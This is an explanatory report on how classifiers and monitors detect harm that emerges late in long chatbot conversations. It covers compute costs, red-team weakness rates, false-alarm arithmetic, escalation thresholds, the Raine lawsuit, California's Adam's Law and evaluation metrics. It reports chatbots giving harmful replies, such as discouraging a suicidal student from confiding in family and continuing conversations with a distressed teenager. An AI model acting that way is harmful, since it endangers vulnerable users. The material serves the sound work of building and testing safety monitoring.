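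Only someone with access to the chatbot's internal states can use these methods. An outside company that receives only the text still needs a separate classifier.

### Anthropic's overhead figures

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated overhead from 1,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai exchanges. The newer system, which also checks every exchange, would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

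In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions. The last column shows how often people hired to attack each system found a serious weakness.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads each reply in context | 150% | 0.009 |
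| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 |

Reading each reply in context required 50% more computing, and the rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half. The rates for the four systems are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses, so the differences between the last three are uncertain.

The third system's first classifier used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the first classifier accounted for 77% of the total compute, so a more efficient second classifier would have saved little. The final system replaced the first classifier with a probe, which passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

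A self-harm classifier might add more than 1% to the computing cost. People discuss sadness, medicines and family quarrels far more often than weapons, so the first stage would probably pass on more cases. The percentage also depends on the chatbot, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to a chatbot that uses less computing.

### Review at intervals

Without caching, reading the prefix every ten turns instead of every turn would cut the total from 6,030,000 tokens to 630,000. But the first check after the harm begins would come at turn 190, by which time all six harmful replies would have reached the student.

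The interval could instead depend on risk. Suppose the system reads the latest ten turns every ten turns at first, then after every turn once it finds a disclosure. It would read 45,000 tokens up to turn 150 and 150,000 afterwards, in total about a third of what it would read by checking every turn from the start. It could also raise an alarm as early as turn 181.

The student's disclosure happens to come just in time for a scheduled check. A disclosure at turn 151 would go unreviewed until turn 160 unless a lightweight classifier also ran on every user message. If the student never disclosed anything, the system would stay on the slower schedule throughout.

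### A note carried forward

Adding a short note about earlier turns to each of the 39 windows is a compromise between using windows alone and rereading everything. Every five turns, a model reads the old note and the new turns and writes an updated note. If the note has up to 200 tokens, the system reads about 189,000 tokens without caching, including 64,400 to update the note, and writes another 7,600. That is more than windows alone, but much less than reading the last ten turns after every exchange.

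The note would probably omit the medicine question, and a classifier that reads only the note and the latest turns couldn't recover it. If the note has a 10% chance of including the question, even a perfect classifier could connect it with the wish to die in only 10% of such cases.

Details can also disappear in later updates. If each update has a 98% chance of preserving a fact, the fact has an 89% chance of surviving the six updates between turns 120 and 150, but only a 52% chance of surviving 32 updates. A summariser can introduce a false statement, and later updates may repeat it. OpenAI's safety summaries carry the same risk.

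Storing the cache instead of a summary would preserve everything, but the classifier would again have to process the full text, where signs of harm are diluted. A better safeguard is to keep the original transcript and reread it after a disclosure. The system could then recover the medicine question even if it was missing from every note.

### What each design sees and forgets

The table compares the designs on the three kinds of late harm. Any of them can include a first classifier that uses little compute, but the system then also misses any harm that classifier marks as safe.

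| Design | Short harmful stretch | Slow build-up | Disclosure that changes an earlier turn | What it forgets | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at the end | Often misses it through dilution | Has all the evidence, but diluted | Has both turns, far apart | Nothing | After the conversation |
| Windows of 10, stride 5 | Good chance | Only if ten turns show it | Only if both turns fit in one window | Everything outside the window | At the end of each window |
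| Last 10 turns, after every turn | Good chance, and early | Only if ten turns show it | Only if both turns fit in one window | Everything older than ten turns | After every turn |
| Whole prefix, after every turn | Diluted, even with caching | Has all the evidence so far | Has both turns once the user makes the disclosure | Nothing | After every turn |
| Turn scores with a cumulative sum | Yes, if several scores rise | Yes, if scores stay above the allowance | No, unless it rescores the old turn | The words behind each score | After every turn |
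| Trained classifier with a memory | Yes, if training included similar harm | Possible, but untested over 200 turns | Only if the memory keeps the earlier turn | Whatever the memory overwrites | After every user message |
| Probe on internal states | Yes, if it doesn't average over the whole text | Untested over 200 turns | Possible, if the states connect the turns | Whatever the states no longer reflect | While the chatbot writes |
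| Windows with a carried note | Good chance | Possible, if the note records the trend | Only if the note includes the earlier turn | Whatever the note leaves out | At the end of each window |
| Rereading after a disclosure | Only if it comes before the disclosure | Only the part before the disclosure | Yes, if the system recognises the disclosure | Nothing, if the operator keeps the transcript | From the disclosure onwards |

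## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and what follows an alarm

Almost all of these designs score a conversation many times, and the operator has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Scoring a conversation more often causes more false alarms, even if the threshold stays the same.

### More looks, more false alarms

Let $a$ be the chance that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless window. If it judges $N$ windows and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $(1-a)^N$. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is therefore

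$$1 - (1 - a)^N.$$

With an error rate of 0.5% per window, the chance of at least one error over the 39 windows of a 200-turn conversation is $1 - 0.995^{39}$, or about 18%. To keep that chance at 1%, the classifier could err on only $1 - 0.99^{1/39} \approx 0.026\%$ of windows, about one in 3,900.

| Judgements per conversation | False-alarm rate per conversation, with 0.5% per judgement | Error rate per judgement that would keep it at 1% |
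|---|---|---|
| 1 (one reading at the end) | 0.5% | 1% |
| 19 (windows of 20, stride 10) | 9.1% | 0.053% |
| 39 (windows of 10, stride 5) | 18% | 0.026% |
| 200 (last 10 turns, after every turn) | 63% | 0.005% |

The true rates are lower when windows overlap, because an innocent message that sets off one window will often set off others that contain it. With a stride of five, most turns belong to two windows. A harmless conversation has on average 39 × 0.005 = 0.195 wrongly flagged windows. If these always came in neighbouring pairs, there would be half as many separate false alarms, and about 9% of harmless conversations would have at least one. The reduction is greater for the design with 200 judgements, because each message is included in ten of them. If its errors came in runs of ten, about 10% of harmless conversations would have a false alarm, instead of 63%.

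Errors also cluster by subject. Suppose the error rate per window is 20% in the 1% of harmless conversations that resemble the pharmacy student's, and 0.3% in the rest. The average is still about 0.5%, but the classifier flags about 12% of harmless conversations instead of 18%. However, it flags nearly all of the conversations like the pharmacy student's.

The false alarm rate in *LongGuard* also grew more slowly than the formula predicts. It rose from 35% with 64 pieces to 75% with 512, but would have reached 97% if errors were independent and the error rate per piece stayed the same. The pieces didn't overlap, so either the errors clustered or the classifiers erred less often on shorter pieces.

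The formula is therefore useful as a warning, but not for setting the threshold. A better method is to run the complete system on many real, harmless conversations and record the highest window score in each. The operator can then set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those conversations exceed, which accounts for the overlap.

The conversations used to set an alarm threshold have to be as long as the ones in actual use. If errors are independent from turn to turn, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations at 200 turns will flag about 2% at 400. The people who talk to the chatbot most would then get the most false alarms.

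### Eighty real cases among 18,000 flags

Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. If windowed review catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 18% of the rest, it produces 80 correct flags and 17,982 false ones, so about one flag in 226 is correct.

Better recall would hardly change this. Perfect recall would add 20 correct flags, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would remove almost 17,000 wrong ones and bring the share of correct flags back to the earlier 7%. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually also misses more harm.

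A second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose a stronger classifier rereads all 18,062 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. That leaves 432 conversations, of which 72 are real cases. If human reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, 83 conversations remain, of which 65 are real cases. At ten minutes a conversation, reviewing the 432 takes 72 hours, compared with about 3,000 hours for all 18,062.

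Each check also misses some real cases, here 15 of the 80 that the windows caught. The 2% is probably optimistic, because the only harmless conversations the second classifier receives are those the first wrongly flagged.

### A threshold for each action

Whether 17,982 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. If the chatbot answers them a little more carefully, most will never notice. If the operator contacts their families, it will frighten thousands of people for nothing and reveal private conversations.

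A simple rule connects the threshold to the action. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged conversation is a real case, $B$ the good that an action does in a real case, and $C$ the harm it does in a false one. The action is worth taking when $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C} = \frac{1}{1 + R}, \qquad R = \frac{B}{C}.$$

$R$ is the number of false alarms worth accepting for each real case. The values in the table are invented.

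| Action | False alarms worth accepting per real case | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply, or a second classifier | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A crisis line shown in the chat | 100 | 1% |
| A human reviewer | 20 | 4.8% |
| A message to an outside contact | 3 | 25% |

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the probability that the student was planning self-harm was 0.5% after the medicine question at turn 120. That justifies a more careful answer but not offering a crisis line. After the student expressed a wish to die at turn 150, the probability is 17%, which is high enough to offer a crisis line and involve a human reviewer. If the system also takes the medicine question into account, the probability rises to 50%, which is high enough to justify messaging an outside contact.

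These ratios are value judgements, and they vary between users. For example, a message to a parent does more harm if the parent is violent, so the probability would have to be higher to justify sending it.

The rule also needs real probabilities, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score of 0.9 usually describes the text, for instance how likely it is to contain self-harm content, which song lyrics and essays can contain too. To estimate the probability that the person is in danger, the operator has to check a sample of conversations with scores near 0.9 and find the share that involved someone in danger.

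Mild actions can also stop working. Someone who has seen the same crisis line message thirty times may no longer read it. The operator can count its earlier responses and escalate when they repeat, for example by bringing in a human reviewer the third time it shows the message in one week.

### Scores and responses in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, includes unusually detailed figures about safety scores, all of which are allegations.

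According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is partly compatible with the complaint, which describes replies that suggested getting help and then continued the conversation. If both accounts are right, the system repeated its mildest response for months while the number of flags kept rising.

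Nobody added up the scores in this case, but an alarm triggered by any single score above 90% would have gone off 23 times. If the figures are correct, the main failure came after detection, because no high score led to a stronger response than a suggestion in the chat.

Adding up flags over time matters more for the other 354, and the result depends on what the system counts. The complaint also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat means one message and "a few dozen" means about 36, roughly 1% of messages carried a flag at both ends of the period. This comparison is rough because the early flags are from December and the early chat volume is from January. A weekly count of flags would have risen about eightfold while an average over all messages barely changed.

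The cumulative sum has a similar weakness here, because each harmless turn lowers it. With the settings used earlier, a score of 0.6 adds 0.35, and three ordinary messages cancel that. A rule that sent the account to a reviewer after five flags in seven days would have gone off before April. But we can't tell from the complaint how many other users reach five flags a week because they are writing a novel or studying psychology, and an operator would need that number before adopting the rule.

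The weekly number of flags may also have risen more steeply than the complaint's two endpoints suggest. If there were no more than three flags a week before January, then over 320 of the 377 came in the last 14 or 15 weeks, an average of about 22 a week.

Adding up risk scores could not have helped with the final photograph, which Adam uploaded hours before his death. The complaint says the photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier messages about suicide, so it would have added nothing to a running total. To recognise the danger, a system would have had to judge the photograph together with those messages.

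The complaint says that OpenAI's systems recorded the scores in real time. However, it attributes the score for the photograph to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score material themselves. If the lawyers obtained some of the scores through the API, those scores show what the classifier could detect, but not necessarily what OpenAI's systems logged at the time.

The complaint also cites a claim in OpenAI's documentation that the Moderation API detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even accuracy that high may not justify drastic action after a flag, because the figure combines missed harm and false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, a harmless conversation with 200 user messages would have a 33% chance of at least one flag, assuming independent errors.

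The lawsuit is one of the twelve listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Superior Court coordinated them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2026 the basic legal questions were still open, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a software-based service, and if the court agrees, product liability claims could fail whatever the scores were.

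### Human review and trusted contacts

A year after Adam's death, OpenAI added a response that reaches beyond the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, such as a friend or relative, to receive an alert. The contact has to accept within a week. An alert then goes through four steps:

1. An automated system detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
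2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message. It gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but includes no chat details or transcript.

The human review protects the contact from false alarms better than it protects the user. In the earlier calculation, the second classifier passed on 360 false cases, and the human reviewers rejected all but 18. Because users are notified before the human review, 360 people would learn that ChatGPT might contact someone about them, although only 18 contacts would receive a mistaken message. The advance notice helps by giving the user a chance to speak to the contact first, but it could also lead some users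 to stop confiding in the chatbot.

The feature can help only people who set it up beforehand. If one adult in twenty had a trusted contact, it would reach about 3 of the 65 real cases in the same calculation. Users can also remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis. For everyone else, the system needs other responses, such as crisis lines.

OpenAI says it tries to review these cases in under an hour, but its announcement doesn't give the share that meet this target. Alerts to parents have sometimes taken longer, and Common Sense Media found one that arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. Even an hour could be too slow for the student, who might read all six harmful replies in fifteen minutes. The system therefore has to make the chatbot's next reply safer without waiting for the reviewer.

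**Backlogs.** Suppose the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example are a normal day's volume. The 432 cases that reach human reviewers each day take 72 hours of work, which requires nine people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Eight people would clear only 384 cases, so the queue would grow by 48 a day. After 30 days, 1,440 cases would be waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue would wait nearly four days.

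A one-hour target needs more than nine people, because alarms arrive unevenly and at night. When a queue forms, reviewers should take the most urgent cases first instead of the oldest. The operator could shorten the queue by raising the threshold for human review, but some real cases would then never reach a reviewer. The operator should report the time in the queue along with the detection delay.

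Human review can also end in an action that warns nobody. Months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's account but did not report it to the police. A ban stops the chatbot from helping through that account, but it doesn't protect potential victims, and the operator no longer sees how that person's conversations develop.

The later attack doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was wrong. Judging the threshold would require knowing how many other accounts contained similar conversations and how many of their owners were dangerous. If one such account in 1,000 belonged to a future attacker, reporting all of them would send the police to 999 people who were not planning an attack for every one who was. Some of those visits could be dangerous, especially if the person was in a mental-health crisis.

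The operator also has options between banning an account and reporting the user to the police. It could have a specialist read the whole account history, or look for a new account opened by the same person. Cases that fall just short of the threshold for a police report also need a date for a second review, since another disclosure may change the assessment.

### Detection and alerts under Adam's Law

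California has written some of these decisions into law. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Its crisis rules for children apply from July 1, 2027.

The law covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone.

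An earlier law, SB 243, requires operators to refer users of any age to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they detect and respond to such thoughts, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

Adam's Law adds a higher threshold for children. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

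- Notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child.
- Give the child a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent service.

An operator can therefore meet this duty without alerting a parent. The enacted text requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, only when the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release about the bill's passage, describes the requirement more broadly as "provisions requiring notice to a parent".

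An earlier version had a lower threshold for alerts. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required notifying a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm. That would probably have produced many more alerts, both correct and mistaken.

The crisis rules set no minimum recall, maximum false-alarm rate or number of turns that a classifier must read. The duty to respond to an imminent threat begins only when the operator "determines" that there is one, so the duty doesn't arise if the classifier misses the danger. Other parts of the law reduce the incentive to leave threats undetected. Operators must assess risks before release and submit to independent audits, and a child who suffers actual harm because of a violation can sue.

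The word "imminent" is hard to apply to a conversation. The complaint in Adam's case quotes ChatGPT mentioning an August date he had given for his suicide, but he died in April. A system that relied on the stated date would have classified the threat as months away. At turn 150, the student expresses a wish to die but gives no date, so the message might lead to a referral without ever counting as an imminent threat.

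Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. If the student were under 18, the chatbot's replies at turns 181 to 186 might fall under this rule. To find such replies, an operator would need a classifier that reads the chatbot's side of the conversation.

The rules on alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, so they wouldn't apply to a child who threatens someone else. A separate California bill, the PAUSE Act, would require a warning in the chat after a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A mistaken warning does little harm, which makes this lower threshold easier to justify.

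The law limits a child's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits. The complaint alleges that Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. Shorter sessions would reduce the amount of harmless text a classifier reads at once, but they would also spread a slow build-up across more conversations.

By default, chatbots must not carry memories between conversations with a child, with exceptions for users aged 16 and over. The definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so an operator could still keep a note about an earlier disclosure. After notifying a parent or learning of serious self-harm, the operator must keep the relevant conversation records for at least three years. Investigators could use those records to find the turn that should have triggered an alarm.

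## Testing whether a system catches late harm

To find the turn that should have triggered an alarm, someone has to read the conversation and mark it. A test of late-harm detection begins with the same task and has five steps:

1. Mark the first harmful turn in every harmful test conversation.
2. Pair each harmful conversation with a harmless one of equal length.
3. Vary the length of the conversation, the position of the harm and its concentration separately.
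4. Run two simple baselines alongside every design.
5. Report recall by depth, detection delay and false alarms per conversation.

### From labels to results

If the whole conversation had only one label, the false alarm about chemistry homework at turn 40 would count as a success. The annotator therefore marks turn 181 as the start of the harm and turn 150 as the point from which to measure the delay for the medicine question.

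The test pairs the student's conversation with a harmless version, which replaces the six harmful replies with equally long ones that encourage the student to talk to their family. The other 194 turns stay the same. They include the student's wish to die, so a classifier that flags every mention of suicide would flag both versions. Testing re-classification requires a different pair. Both conversations contain the medicine question at turn 120, but at turn 150 one user says they wish to die and the other says they are nervous about an exam. The system passes if it raises the score of turn 120 only for the user who wishes to die. *LongGuard* made a similar comparison by placing safe and unsafe passages in harmless text.

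Lengthening a conversation adds either harmless turns around the harm or more harm, so the test has to vary length in both ways.

| What varies | Turns in the conversation | Harmful turns | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 200 | 6 in a row | Starting at turn 1, 98 or 181 |
| Length, with the same amount of harm | 100, 200 or 400 | 6 in a row | Nine tenths of the way through |
| Length, with the same share of harm | 100, 200 or 400 | 3, 6 or 12 in a row | Nine tenths of the way through |
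| Concentration | 200 | 6 | In a row, or one every 5 or 20 turns |

The tester should compare the system with two baselines. One reads the whole transcript once, and the other takes the highest single-turn score. A complicated design that can't beat both isn't worth the added complexity. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, a weighted sum of three signals did worse than the highest value of one signal on two of three test sets. The tester should also set every threshold so that all the designs flag the same share of harmless conversations. Otherwise a design may appear to catch more harm only because it flags more conversations overall.

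A pooled score can hide a system's failure to catch late harm. Suppose the harm comes early in 80 test conversations and late in 20. A system that catches 76 of the early cases and 4 of the late ones has a recall of 80% overall but 20% on late harm.

Average delay can mislead too, because it leaves out the cases a system misses. If one system catches 50 of 100 cases immediately and another catches the same 50 immediately and 40 more after four turns, the first has the shorter average delay. A better figure is the share of all harmful cases a system flags within a set number of turns. Within five turns, that share is 50% for the first system and 90% for the second.

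### The early-risk detection error

Researchers have tried to combine accuracy and delay in one number. The best-known attempt comes from eRisk, a series of shared tasks in which research teams search the same set of Reddit posts for early signs of conditions such as depression. According to *t-SS3* (2019), the organisers of the 2017 and 2018 tasks divided each user's posts into ten chunks. After each chunk, a system could flag the user or wait for more posts.

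The early-risk detection error, or ERDE, gives every decision a cost. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the formula, which Losada and Crestani proposed in 2016:

$$\text{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{fp} & \text{for a false alarm} \\ c_{fn} & \text{for a miss} \\ c_{tp}\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{k - o}}\right) & \text{for a correct alarm after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{for correctly raising no alarm.} \end{cases}$$

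The deadline $o$ is the number of posts at which a correct alarm has lost half its value. With a deadline of 50 and $c_{tp} = 1$, an alarm after 48 posts costs

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.12.$$

The penalty for a delayed alarm is 0.5 after 50 posts and 0.88 after 52, so an alarm loses nearly all its value within a few posts around the deadline.

With the penalties that eRisk used, the measure counts a late correct alarm as a miss, although both papers describe it as a false positive. The penalty was 1 for a miss and 0.13 for a false alarm, which was the share of depressed users in the test set (52 of 401).

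With those costs, a system that flagged all 401 users after their first post would have an average cost of about 0.11, lower than the 0.13 for a system that flagged nobody. More generally, if a share $q$ of users is at risk and a false alarm costs $q$, flagging everyone has an average cost of about $q(1-q)$, which is always less than the $q$ for flagging no one. An operator who uses ERDE should instead base the cost of a false alarm on what the alarm does to people.

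ERDE also measures delay from the first post, which makes it unsuitable for late harm. If each turn counts as one item and the deadline is 50 items, ERDE penalizes an alarm at turn 184 of the student's conversation as heavily as a miss, although the harm began only three turns earlier. It gives almost no penalty to an unfounded alarm at turn 40.

The remedy is to count delay from the start of the harm. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (2022) defines the penalty for delay this way, relative to the period in which an alarm would be correct, and adds separate penalties for missed events and unnecessary alarms. The harm starts at turn 181, so an alarm at turn 184 comes on the fourth harmful turn, and $k = 4$. With a deadline of five harmful turns, the penalty is 0.27. It would be 0.02 at turn 181 and 0.73 at turn 186. Any alarm before turn 181 would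 count as false.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests setting an individual deadline for each user, based on their behaviour. In its data, even the users labelled negative were already at some risk, so a system had to recognise when someone crossed a threshold. The student is in a similar position after turn 150. There is already reason for concern, and the test is whether the system notices that the chatbot has made things worse.

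### Moving windows in grooming detection

In online grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. The chats often begin with harmless conversation, so grooming researchers faced the problem of late harm before chatbots were common. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) moved a window of 50 messages through each chat and used a version of BERT to classify each window. The system counted the flagged windows among the last ten and raised a warning once the count passed a threshold of five.

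The system never declared an ongoing chat safe. Otherwise a predator could have evaded it with a long, harmless opening.

The grooming chats were real conversations between predators and adult volunteers who posed as children. The best of three versions of the system warned after a median of 18 messages. On short extracts, its precision was 82% and its recall 96%. Raising the threshold increased precision, but warnings came later and the system missed more grooming.

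To combine accuracy with earliness, Vogt and colleagues used latency-weighted F1, which *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) describes as an answer to the limitations of ERDE. It multiplies F1 by a speed between 0 and 1. The speed is 1 minus the median penalty over all correct warnings, and the penalty for a warning after $l$ messages is

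$$\text{penalty}(l) = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-p(l-1)}}.$$

Vogt and colleagues chose $p$ so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at 90 messages, when a typical chat contained about 20 grooming messages. The penalty rises much more gradually than ERDE's but also starts at the first message. In the student's conversation, the reply at turn 181 is message 362, so even a perfect detector that reacted at once would get a penalty of 0.98, and therefore a speed of 0.02. Vogt and colleagues found that the number of messages before a chat became suspicious varied so much that it would be better to set $p$ separately for each chat.

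*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early warnings of grooming came at the right moments. It used chats with a label on each line, and a line counted as risky if it introduced a sexual topic or was an attempt to arrange contact in person. Nearly half of the best system's warnings came on lines with no sign of grooming, and another 29% came during an exchange of personal details. The usual scoring counts all of these warnings as successes because each chat as a whole was grooming.

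The stricter scoring cut the system's precision from 21.5% to 4.7%. Both figures are far below 82% mainly because this test had 170 harmless chats for every grooming chat. An and colleagues then trained a model on the line labels and rewarded it for early warnings on risky lines. This model reached 47.5% precision and still caught 98% of the grooming, but its warnings came somewhat later.

Their scoring may be too strict, because a risky turn ten turns earlier is still in the window and can justify an alarm on a harmless one. Counting any alarm after the first harmful turn as correct avoids this problem and still reveals alarms that come before the harm.

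The difference in chat length is a more serious weakness. In An and colleagues' test, the grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages and the harmless ones 36. When Vogt and colleagues built the data, they removed all harmless extracts of more than 150 messages. A rule that flagged every chat at message 151, regardless of content, would have raised no false alarms and caught every grooming chat of more than 150 messages.

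Short harmless chats also make false alarms look rare. Judging from the figures, the older system flagged about 2% of these chats. If its errors were independent and continued at the same rate per message, it would flag about 70% of harmless chats that were as long as the grooming ones.

### A near-perfect score from length alone

*PsychoPass* shows how much a difference in length can contribute to a good result. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 conversations in which an automated attacker tried to draw harmful material out of one of four chatbots. They converted every message into an embedding and treated each conversation as a path through the embedding space. They then gave a simple classifier features such as the path's length and how often it turned back, and had it classify attacks as successful or failed.

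The classifier initially scored 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, but to reach that score it needed only to tell short conversations from long ones. Attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eight-turn limit.

Removing the number of turns from the features left the score at 0.991, because a conversation with more messages also has a longer path. Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six, and the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal.

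Some signal remained, and it appeared early. The classifier scored 0.61 on the first two turns alone. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49 on four turns, which is no better than chance, and 0.57 on six.

The remaining signal is weak. With length equalised at six turns, about 30% of the attacks the classifier predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in that set. Equalising the length also excluded nearly nine tenths of the successful attacks, because only about 640 of about 5,240 lasted six turns. The result therefore describes only slow successes. All the conversations used one method of attack, and one model classified the outcomes.

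The test also contained no harmless conversations. It measured whether an attack would work, so even the 0.70 score doesn't show that the method can tell an attacker from an ordinary user.

Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalizing conversation length. A tester could add the number of turns as another baseline. If turn count separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, the test set needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare classifiers.

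### Raters, judges and disputed turns

All of these measures depend on the labels. Labeling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model label most of the turns and then check a sample themselves.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, did this for eight risky behaviours in chatbot replies. In one, the chatbot presents itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them, which is close to the harm at turns 181 to 186. Judge models labelled 47,062 generated replies. One person then labelled a sample and agreed with the models on 92.4% of 2,959 labels.

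Agreement with one person can't show how often two people would disagree. When harm is rare, a raw agreement percentage can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Only 2.7% of the labels in this collection were positive, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched 97.3% of them. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this by choosing a more balanced sample for the human check.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement between raters, corrected for chance; 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 560 messages from real conversations. Three human raters agreed with each other at 0.613, and a model agreed with the human majority at 0.566. The model therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other,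 but neither figure is high enough to treat a single label as certain.

Two of the researchers reread every message that the model had flagged with the most serious labels. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts, so without this check more than a third of the violence labels would have been wrong.

Rereading flagged messages removes false alarms but can't find messages the model missed. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their classifiers to real chats, they checked only the flagged replies by hand, so they could estimate precision but not recall.

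Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if the sample is very large. In the earlier example, windowed review misses 20 harmful conversations among about 82,000 that it doesn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 78% chance of containing none of them. Drawing most of the sample from conversations that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, is more efficient. Constructed pairs measure recall more directly, because the tester already knows where the harm is.

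Experts may not agree on where the harm begins. In the SIM-VAIL study, two doctors' ratings of the same turns correlated at only 0.41, and Vogt and colleagues considered the choice of a first grooming message highly subjective. A majority vote would produce a precise-looking label that hides this uncertainty.

Suppose instead that three clinicians place the start of the student's harm at turns 181, 183 and 184. The tester can keep all three labels and treat the start as a range. An alarm before turn 181 is false by all three labels, and one at turn 186 is two to five turns late. An alarm at turn 182 is one turn late by the first label but early by the other two, so it belongs in a separate category.

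Clinicians may also disagree about whether a reply is harmful at all. Those conversations should stay in the test and be reported separately. Leaving them out would make the test easier and remove the sympathetic-sounding replies that systems are most likely to miss. If the clinicians disagree because the policy is vague, for instance about whether a chatbot may ever advise someone to avoid a relative, the operator has to decide what the policy means before testing the classifier.

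### Real long conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied chat logs that are among the closest real counterparts to the student's conversation. The logs come from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A model labelled each message for 28 features, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious.

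Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small number must have been very long. A person could also have a harmful exchange in a short conversation after weeks of earlier conversations. A test that treats each conversation separately would miss that history.

The logs give some indication of where harm appears. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This doesn't show that such messages prolonged the conversations, since someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write them. These figures also don't give the turn at which harm typically starts, but anyone with the logs could estimate it from the message labels.

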